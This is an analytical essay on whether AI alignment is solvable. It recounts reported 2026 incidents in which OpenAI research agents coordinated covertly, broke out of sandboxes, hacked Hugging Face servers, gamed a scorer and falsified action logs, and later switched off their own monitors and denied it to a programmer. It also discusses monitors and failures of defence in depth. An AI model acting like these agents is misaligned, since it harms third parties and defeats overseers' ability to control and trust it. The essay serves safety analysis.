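Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, thinks alignment has turned out easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* sets out their reasons.

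He gives three reasons for thinking that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Each model takes a great deal of capital to build, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been very smooth. If he is right, there may never be a first critical attempt of the kind MIRI describes. Developers would instead build a long series of slightly more capable systems and have a chance to learn from each one.

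The argument also draws on how today's models learn. AlphaGo Zero, which MIRI cites for its speed, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a system of that kind. Language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which Garriga-Alonso says gives them a fairly good understanding of human values. This removes an old worry that machines might not grasp what people want. But a swindler also understands honesty, and a model that understands human values may still not act on them.

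Researchers also have better ways to practise now. They build "model organisms", models with a deliberately induced fault, and test which remedies work. They also use weaker models to help supervise stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic versions of this approach had worked better than he expected.

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He thinks current models are better aligned than he had expected. This is one expert's judgement, and 5 per cent would still be an enormous risk. But a drop of at least fivefold, by someone who had been very worried, is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers can learn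 nothing from working on weaker systems.

### Whether the lessons carry over

People who think alignment must work the first time reply that all this experience comes from systems people can still overpower. Leike himself accepts this, saying researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects trouble particularly when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what it is doing.

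OpenAI described a small example in July 2026. Its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction on what they could do. A newer model, which could work on a problem for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways around the restriction. Years of experience with the earlier models would have been a poor guide to how the newer one behaved.

Both sides agree that people can learn from failures they survive. Such lessons protect people at the critical moment only if serious faults appear while systems are still weak enough to stop, someone notices them, and the remedies work on the stronger systems that follow. An incident at OpenAI the same month offers evidence on all three conditions.

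### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it succeeded. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. It had also switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to find out what the models could do. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed.

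The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found login credentials that people had accidentally left on the public internet, exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's software, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers.

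Many of these agents had exercises that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions online. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

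No person told the agents to do any of this. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. Some refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Others damaged their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. Every case it found was a small test, and the reasoning it read was about fooling the scoring program, not people. However, METR could not rule out subtler cases.

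Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs six days later. Because people could still stop the agents, the incident was not a first critical attempt, and it cannot show what a system able to take over would do. It does show that a serious fault can appear in time for people to stop it, which the argument from iteration requires.

But people were slow to notice it. An agent left the first such message on 12 May, during training. By late May one OpenAI team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. The security team closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the shared service. By 8 July the agents had found another route to the internet and set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks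 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. By the end of that week the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### What OpenAI learned and changed

OpenAI traced the behaviour to four patterns: cheating for a higher score, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. It found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. It believes the secret communication grew out of exercises that taught agents to work together. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 exercises, out of 898, that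 no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

The strongest support for the argument from iteration was evidence that existing safeguards would have helped. In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure while working on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. OpenAI also says that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But this estimate is for the monitoring system it had in late August, and it depends on the agents writing their plans where a monitor could read them. METR found that the agents tried to disguise their actions but not their reasoning. A more capable system might disguise both.

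Outsiders know less about the causes. METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the research model. Its agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's remedies were likely to work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks independent investigators need, including the ability to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. Until investigators have that access, the explanation of the agents' behaviour rests mainly on OpenAI's own analysis.

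OpenAI now requires its monitors to run whenever it trains or tests models at or above this level with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It has also isolated its sandboxes more strictly. It is training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It also paused some of its training, which set its research back considerably.

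In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It conceded that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. MIRI's worry about the first critical attempt is an extreme version of the same point.

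### Whether the lessons held

After July, OpenAI cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and gave them a stored copy of the web to practise on. On 20 September a model got out anyway through a configuration error, according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), and OpenAI paused the training again. It then had teams of its own agents attack its defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside world. OpenAI says they found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

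OpenAI's safety monitoring also failed twice within a week. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), on 3 October an agent with instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying some code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off, and said it had no satisfying explanation. These episodes did less damage than the July attack but are more worrying in one respect, because monitoring is the safeguard that OpenAI says would have caught that attack.

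Later that month METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

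In another case, a fix may have caused a new problem. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training its models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

The number of incidents is harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covered the first reports under a new disclosure policy. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company had flagged two further incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has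 notified more than 100 organisations. A search this thorough will find more incidents even if the models are behaving better, so a rising count does not show that the remedies failed. However, the delays mean that serious failures can go unnoticed for months.

The lessons from July held only in part. In September a single research model gained limited internet access, which is far less serious than 700 agents breaking into another company's servers. But the same general failures kept recurring in new ways, and most of the improvement came from better containment and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A system able to take over would, by definition, be able to defeat its containment, so better containment and monitoring count for less against MIRI's argument than an equal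 improvement in alignment would.

The incident also weakens the strongest form of MIRI's case, in which a dangerous system might arrive with almost no warning. The July agents coordinated in secret, tried to deceive their evaluators and seized computers while people could still stop them. Developers may therefore get several rehearsals before a first critical attempt, but the value of those rehearsals depends on how long before that attempt they happen. Amodei has warned, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a rival company, and the disaster he forecasts is one humanity could survive. But OpenAI took 68 days to get from the first message to the alarm, and at that speed a developer would notice only a handful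 of such failures before Amodei's deadline.

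## The case that alignment is not one problem with one solution

MIRI and its critics disagree about how many chances developers will get, but both treat alignment as a definite goal that developers could reach. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) rejects that assumption. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, claims that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody could guarantee it even if it had one, and that it would not be enough to keep society safe. The first claim is most relevant to the comparison with the Manhattan Project, because the project's engineers knew what a bomb had to do, even though they disagreed about how to build one.

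### Why human values give no single target

Großmann wants developers to specify the target before a system acts, because an "intention" is easy to reinterpret afterwards. It might mean the instruction a user gave, her wider goal, the result she expected, or a result she would have approved of. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time would probably have welcomed the invention. If transformers eventually cause severe harm, anyone who judges by results would have to call the system misaligned decades after it acted. Negligence law judges people on what they could have known when they acted, and Großmann wants the same rule for AI.

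But anyone who tries to set a target, he thinks, faces a normative, an epistemic and a dynamic problem.

The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. People want different things, and counting votes does not always settle the matter. Suppose an AI system sometimes has to choose between honesty, privacy and safety, and three equally large groups rank them as follows:

- Group A: honesty, privacy, safety
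- Group B: privacy, safety, honesty
- Group C: safety, honesty, privacy

If two thirds of people prefer honesty to privacy, two thirds prefer privacy to safety, and two thirds prefer safety to honesty, then whichever value an AI system puts first, a majority would prefer another. If people vote on two of the values and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Großmann cites the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who used later results of the same kind to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Real opinions don't always form a circle like this, and societies get by with imperfect voting rules, but somebody has to choose the rule.

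A developer also cannot avoid choosing between values by giving the system several and leaving them unranked. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that the system must still choose one action over another, and that this choice ranks the values.

Developers already make such choices on a small scale. Großmann describes researchers who removed a language system's association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which was a harmful stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. Few people would dispute that judgment, but a system that answers questions on every subject will require many that are contentious.

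The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. Behaviour is weak evidence of values, because someone who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, or may have misread the question. Consequences are hard to predict too. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which looks harmless. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, and someone who wants to cause disease could use the same help.

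This example is a good argument against judging alignment by consequences, but a weak one against intent alignment. A human chemist who gave the same help in good faith would have done nothing wrong, and under Großmann's own rule the AI system was aligned when it acted.

### How AI can change its own target

The dynamic problem is that the target of alignment, people's values, changes over time. Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed a great deal within a few decades, so a system that followed the majority view of 1970 would offend many people now. Großmann's main worry is that AI itself will cause some of this change. He uses the term "performative target shift" for the way a system's actions can change the values by which people later judge it.

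Suppose 70 per cent of a bank's customers want its AI system to ask before moving their money, so the bank makes that a rule. After three years of good service, customers are used to the system and only 30 per cent still want it to ask. If it now moves money without asking, it breaks the rule but does what most customers want, and its own behaviour helped change their minds. A less honest system could produce the same change by flattering customers or wearing them down. If the bank measured alignment by customer satisfaction, it would mistake that manipulation for an improvement.

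Keeping the original rule would prevent this kind of cheating, but it would also hold the system to values that people might have good reasons to abandon.

Spizzirri thinks a value can change in meaning as well as in popularity. His example is a system that developers train to get a user's consent before doing anything important. At first, consent means that the user says yes. Later, the system becomes part of users' daily lives and builds an emotional bond with them, and they say yes to things they would otherwise have refused. The system still gets explicit approval, but users may no longer be giving it freely. The original rule doesn't distinguish between free and unfree approval because nobody needed that distinction when the rule was written.

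He objects only to targets that nobody can revise. He says a fixed target is often adequate for a limited tool under human supervision, but becomes dangerous in an autonomous system that changes the world around it. He wants AI whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, though he admits that nobody yet knows whether this is achievable. Such a system may also develop bad values.

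Neither Großmann nor Spizzirri measures how quickly AI changes people's values, so the size of the problem is unknown. Their arguments show that a target for a widely used system needs a revision procedure and limits on how the system may influence the people doing the revising, which is a weaker conclusion than saying no target exists.

### When one kind of alignment works against another

Researchers don't agree on what they are trying to align either. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) reviewed how the machine learning literature uses "AI alignment", asking in each case what researchers want to align and with what. Their review was a conceptual analysis and collected no data. They found three ideals, which the last column of this table applies to the misaligned helpline.

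| Ideal | What researchers align | What they align it with | A failure on the helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure | The developers' intentions | The system hangs up on difficult callers |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in everyday use | An outside moral or social standard | It understands callers with some accents badly, so they get worse service |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced AI | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | A far more capable version hides its goals until nobody can stop it |

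Their main example of a conflict concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Researchers who worry about misinformation want to reduce them, and a model that gets its facts right is also more useful. But some of those facts may be about the model itself, such as how its developers test it and what their monitoring can detect. A model with hidden goals could use this knowledge to recognise a test, deliberately perform badly on it, or evade monitoring. Someone who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover might therefore oppose training a model to hallucinate less unless the training came with safeguards against such behaviour.

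Nobody has shown that this happens. Jha and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how much methods that reduce hallucinations also improve the abilities a model would need for scheming. The example also conflates two kinds of harm. More accurate knowledge would make a model with bad goals more dangerous, but it would not make its goals worse.

Recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a website, are a clearer example. Suppose an engineer makes one better at predicting what users will click on, as the company intended. If people click most on posts that make them angry, the improved system will show them more of those posts and may leave them more polarised. Bringing the system closer to the company's goal would then have moved it further from a social one.

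Jha and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from such conflicts. They say no single ideal can unify the others if any intervention advances one while setting back another. But a trade-off only prevents us from maximizing everything, and we can still meet several standards at once. Making a bridge lighter can weaken it, yet engineers build bridges that are both light enough and strong enough. Jha and colleagues also accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves more than one ideal. They have shown that success in one sense of alignment does not guarantee success in another, but not how often the two conflict.

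They also point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority mostly do so because they think it is unlikely. This helps the other side, because that part of the disagreement is about facts and evidence could narrow it.

### Alignment as a problem of governance

Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains these conflicts with an idea from economics. When one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), the agent may not do what the principal wants. For example, a builder paid by the day has a reason to work slowly. Conflicting interests are not enough to cause the problem, because a homeowner who could see everything the builder did could write a contract that rewarded good work. The problem can also arise without conflicting interests, since a builder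 who wants what the homeowner wants may still get the job wrong if he lacks information that she has.

LaCroix treats an AI system as the agent, and argues that delegation to it can go wrong along three axes. On the objectives axis, the goal developers program is a poor substitute for what they want. On the information axis, people cannot see how the system works, check its results, or tell in advance what it can do. On the principals axis, the people concerned want different things. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, run, regulate or use the system, from "stakeholders", whose lives it affects, though many people belong to both groups.

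His example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Developers have no data on future crimes, so they train the software on past arrests, which partly reflect where the police chose to go. The software sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and the new data seem to confirm the forecast. This is a failure of objectives. Residents usually can't inspect or correct the software, which is a failure of information. The police may also be content with a system that residents consider unjust. Better crime data would improve the objective but not give residents a say.

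Writers often divide alignment into a normative problem, choosing the right values, and a technical one, building them into a machine. LaCroix thinks both belong mainly to the objectives axis. Even if everyone agreed on the right values and engineers encoded them perfectly, a company might still keep its data secret and decide alone where to use the system, and outsiders might have no way to check it. Secrecy and unequal power cause these failures, so neither moral philosophy nor better code would remove them. LaCroix concludes that alignment is chiefly a matter of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs.

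He goes too far in placing the technical problem on a single axis. He says the information axis includes the difficulty of overseeing systems too complex for people to check, which is a central topic of technical research. His argument about secrecy is stronger. A tool for reading a model's internal workings doesn't help outsiders if the company won't let them use it, and METR faced a similar limit when it investigated the Hugging Face attack without being able to run the research model.

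LaCroix also expects alignment to become harder as systems grow more general, spread into more parts of life and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists could state AlphaFold's goal formally, and relatively few people had a stake in what that goal should be. A superintelligence in general use would be at the opposite extreme.

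### Whether "solving alignment" makes sense

LaCroix calls talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake, meaning that it treats alignment as the wrong kind of thing, because alignment is a class of problems, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. But infectious disease is also a class of problems, and doctors eradicated one of them, smallpox. By LaCroix's own account, AlphaFold shows that people can align some systems completely.

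*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a better argument. It raises a serious objection to aligning AI with each of the proposed candidates: individual users, shareholders, democratic majorities, developers and objective morality. Users, for example, gave good ratings to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered them, and the company had to withdraw it. It also argues that because people and AI systems will both keep changing, alignment is ongoing work, like maintaining a marriage, raising a child, conducting diplomacy or managing an economy, rather than a problem that a single paper could solve.

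The comparison with marriage is weaker than the one with economic policy. Both partners in a marriage have their own interests, whereas LaCroix holds that an AI system has only the objectives that people give it. If he is right, people will mostly be negotiating with each other.

One commenter replied that if an automated system were generally good at managing and negotiating such things, that system would be the solution. This is a good answer to the argument from change, because one solution can work under changing conditions. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather does.

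The reply is weaker on disagreement, because a thermostat doesn't decide how warm the room should be. The commenter says that people who talk about solving alignment either leave out the question "aligned to whom?" or assume that the answer is something like objective morality. A system with power over the process could also cause performative target shift deliberately. If it had to keep everyone happy with the temperature, it might find it easier to persuade them that they liked the cold.

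People would also need a way to know whether such a manager was doing its job. The post raises a similar difficulty about asking an AI to discover objective morality, since people could not check the answer and would have to assume that the AI was already aligned. The commenter adds that the managing system would have to win against its rivals, including humans, and that many people think it unwise to build such a system. The reply shows that it makes sense to speak of solving alignment, but its solution would require people to trust a very powerful system before they could verify that it was trustworthy.

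### Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), uses the word in a less demanding way. By his definition, people solve the alignment problem if they do all of the following:

1. They avoid losing control to AI systems that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended.
2. They gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases.
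3. They build superintelligent AI agents.
4. They become able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

Carlsmith says people have "avoided" the alignment problem if they keep control but never build superintelligent agents, and "handled" it if they build the agents but can use them safely only for limited purposes, such as research in mathematics. He counts both as ways of not failing, and says people should go without the agents' benefits if safety requires it.

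Carlsmith's definition allows an AI system to have imperfect values. He thinks people may be able to restrict what the system can do, train it to follow rules such as not lying, and keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. If so, they will be able to deal with its mistakes. He doesn't take for granted, as some writers have, that a superintelligence will resist correction and that a small error in its goals would therefore ruin the future. Those writers have thought that it must fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

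The solution also does not have to last forever. Carlsmith mainly wants people to have safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next, including designing later AI systems. He can therefore agree that alignment needs constant maintenance and still say that someone has solved a definite problem.

Carlsmith's narrow focus also avoids much of the disagreement about values. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) said that "alignment" had come to cover almost everything involved in making AI's behaviour good for society. He was concerned only with the danger that AI systems will turn against people and take power from them, probably by force. People who disagree about taxation or abortion can agree that they don't want that. LaCroix argues that there are effectively no values everyone shares, which may be true of detailed preferences but not of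 a ban on exterminating humanity. Vague intentions also matter less here. Carlsmith says that if a company's written rules somehow implied that its AI should kill everyone, we could safely conclude that the company had not intended this.

This definition leaves a lot out, and Carlsmith admitted in earlier notes, also called *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, that it was "somewhat deviant". If a doomsday cult built an AI system to destroy the world and the system obeyed, it would not have gone rogue in his sense. One developer might also solve the problem when another developer's rogue system was already beyond anyone's control. Carlsmith accepts that solving alignment is not "enough on its own".

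In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that aligning AI does not require a great philosophical achievement. But he supports this with a view about what gives people's ideal values their authority. That question is disputed in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected to staking humanity's future on any such theory yet.

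Carlsmith's emphasis on correction suggests an answer, since people who can still correct their AI systems can put off the philosophical question. But this works only if the systems don't quietly shape people's opinions in the meantime. Carlsmith concedes that the line between persuasion and manipulation can be hard to draw and that some borderline cases might matter a great deal, but he expects preventing the flagrant cases to help a lot. Performative target shift is a problem even for his modest version of alignment, because people whose views an AI system has gradually changed may see nothing to correct.

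### Agreeing on a process

Preventing a violent takeover doesn't settle what AI systems should do the rest of the time. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning them with principles produced by a fair process, so that people with different values can accept them, much as the losers of an election accept the new government.

Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but he says it only moves the problem, because people must now define a fair process. That could still be worthwhile, since citizens who will never agree about taxation often agree to hold elections and obey courts. They can also repeat the process when their values change, which would answer Spizzirri's complaint about targets that nobody can revise.

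LaCroix replies that a fair process mostly helps on the principals axis. Developers would still have to turn the agreed principles into an objective, and would do it imperfectly. Outsiders might still be unable to inspect the system. People with more money or expertise would probably have more influence over the process, as would an AI system that shaped public opinion. These limits are serious, but they are reasons to add audits and disclosure rules to a fair process, which LaCroix himself treats as a useful part of governance.

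The critics are right about alignment in its broad sense. No laboratory discovery could settle which values a general-purpose AI system should serve, and a company that claimed to have settled this would be making a political decision for everyone else. The critics' arguments are much weaker against the narrow goal of stopping AI systems from seizing power that nobody meant them to have. People with very different values share that goal. It is also definite enough that researchers could succeed or fail at it, though it may turn out to be unachievable.

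The proposals for a crash programme differ on what AI should be aligned with. Salon wanted to align it with "social values", which no research programme could do without first deciding whose values to use. OpenAI's Superalignment team chose human intent, which is closer to an engineering target, but the team would still have had to decide whose intent should prevail when a user, a company and the public wanted different things.

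## Alignment as a risk that can be measured and lowered

Aviation engineers estimate how often each dangerous failure will happen and improve the aircraft until the estimate is low enough. Some people want to treat alignment the same way, as a risk to lower rather than a problem to solve. They ask how likely a system is to cause a particular harm in a particular use, and whether that likelihood is acceptable. This requires deciding which harms count, but not first settling what human values are. On this view, modest improvements are worth having unless nearly all the danger disappears at a single threshold, as MIRI's side expects.

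### What an estimate of risk needs

Safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system they are assessing, with the parts the designer controls inside it and the rest of the world outside, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. A boundary that is too small leaves out risks the designer should deal with, and one that is too large makes the designer responsible for risks nobody on the project can affect. The engineers then state the conditions in which people will use the system, because the same machine can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

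Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write and run code on its internal network. The system is the model, the software that gives it tools, and the monitor that reads its actions. The setting is a network that is supposed to block outside connections. The harm must be an event specific enough for people to count, such as the agent sending company data to an outside address. "Misalignment" is too vague, because two people reading the same log could disagree about how often it had happened.

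The company then estimates how often the harm will happen and how bad it will be. If the agent tries to send data out in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and the network blocks 99 of every 100 attempts, there will be an average of one leak per 100,000 tasks. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks a year should expect a leak about once a decade, while a firm that runs a million should expect ten a year. If each leak costs £50,000, the larger firm expects to lose £500,000 a year and can compare this with the price of better blocking. It should also set a separate limit on the worst leaks, since the average loss can look acceptable even when a rare leak would bankrupt the firm.

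Next, someone has to say how much risk is tolerable. American and European aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they generally read as less than one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one severely damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If each of the world's little over 400 reactors only just met that benchmark, such an accident would happen somewhere about every 25 years on average. In both cases the regulators specify an event and a unit of exposure, so an outsider can argue about whether a design meets the figure.

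OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as having High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment for High models, and also during development for Critical ones. Whoever applies this standard must judge what probability of harm is tolerable.

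A limit also needs someone with the power to enforce it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of them belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from a regulator before its planes can carry passengers.

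Whoever can order a stop must also be able to carry it out in time. When a research model slipped past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI now has a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Detection time and stopping time make good operational measures, which are quantities with a stated measurement procedure and a threshold for action. Fifteen minutes is a great improvement on the 68 days OpenAI needed in the summer, although the September model did far less that could have gone unnoticed.

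Finally, the company revises its estimate after incidents. OpenAI's July agents undermined a basic assumption of the method by leaving the setting that OpenAI had chosen for them, whereas an airliner doesn't look for a way out of the conditions in which its engineers tested it. Long also notes that safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from intended use and leave deliberate attacks aside. An agent that searches for gaps in its sandbox behaves more like an attacker than like a worn part. Long concludes that anyone who applies these methods to advanced AI faces unsolved scientific questions about how such agents work. The warning is fair, but a company that uses the method can at least identify which questions it has not answered.

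### How small yearly risks add up

A risk that looks small in one year can be large over a generation. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 30 years safely is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of one.

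| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

To keep the 30-year risk below 1 per cent, people would have to hold the yearly risk to about 1 in 3,000.

The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, but safety work is supposed to reduce it. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every five years, the 30-year total falls from 26 to about 9 per cent. Roughly half of that 9 per cent comes from the first five years, so an early improvement lowers the total much more than the same improvement made later.

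Risks from different developers also add up. If five companies each run a 0.2 per cent risk a year, their combined risk is almost 1 per cent a year, even though each could honestly call its own share small. A limit for one model or company therefore has to be based on a limit for the whole industry.

The size of the harm matters as well. There are about eight billion people, so a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of eight million deaths a year. No regulator would license an aircraft or a reactor with that expected death toll. David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the overall chance of human extinction from AI to between 5 and 8 per cent. Even if the true risk is a tenth of that, it is still far above what people accept from other technologies.

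### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers usually combine several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once, which is called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this with the "unitary model", the search for one extremely dependable technique that would solve alignment. A Manhattan Project for alignment, in its simplest form, is a search of that kind. Dung and Mai prefer defence in depth because no known technique is reliable enough by itself. In their example, one technique that fails 1 per cent of the time gives a 1 per cent risk, while ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If the ten always fail in the same cases, however, the risk is 10 per cent and nine of them add nothing.

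Real safeguards usually fall between these extremes. Suppose alignment training, a sandbox and a monitor each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, all three miss together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose half of each safeguard's misses share a single cause that defeats all three, and that this cause is present in 5 per cent of cases. In the other 95 per cent, each safeguard has to miss about 5.3 per cent on its own to bring its total to 10. The chance that all three miss is then

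0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

The risk is about 5 per cent, fifty times the estimate that assumes the safeguards fail independently. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 5 per cent, but halving the probability of the shared cause would cut it to about 2.5 per cent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

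OpenAI's recent experience includes plausible examples of alignment and monitoring failing together. In October, one of its agents removed its own monitor, so a failure of alignment also became a failure of monitoring. A model that stopped writing down its plans would weaken the monitors in the same way. OpenAI says it evaluates how easily monitors can catch bad behaviour, which it calls "monitorability", both during training and before deployment. It relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring while a model is in training, and more on alignment once the model has wider access to the world. A weakness shared by alignment and monitoring would matter most at that later stage.

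Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques by asking how each would fare under seven unfavourable conditions. Three fit easily into the way companies train models now. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like. In learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers, guided by written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor. Two others would cost a little more or are less established. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjusts them.

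| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
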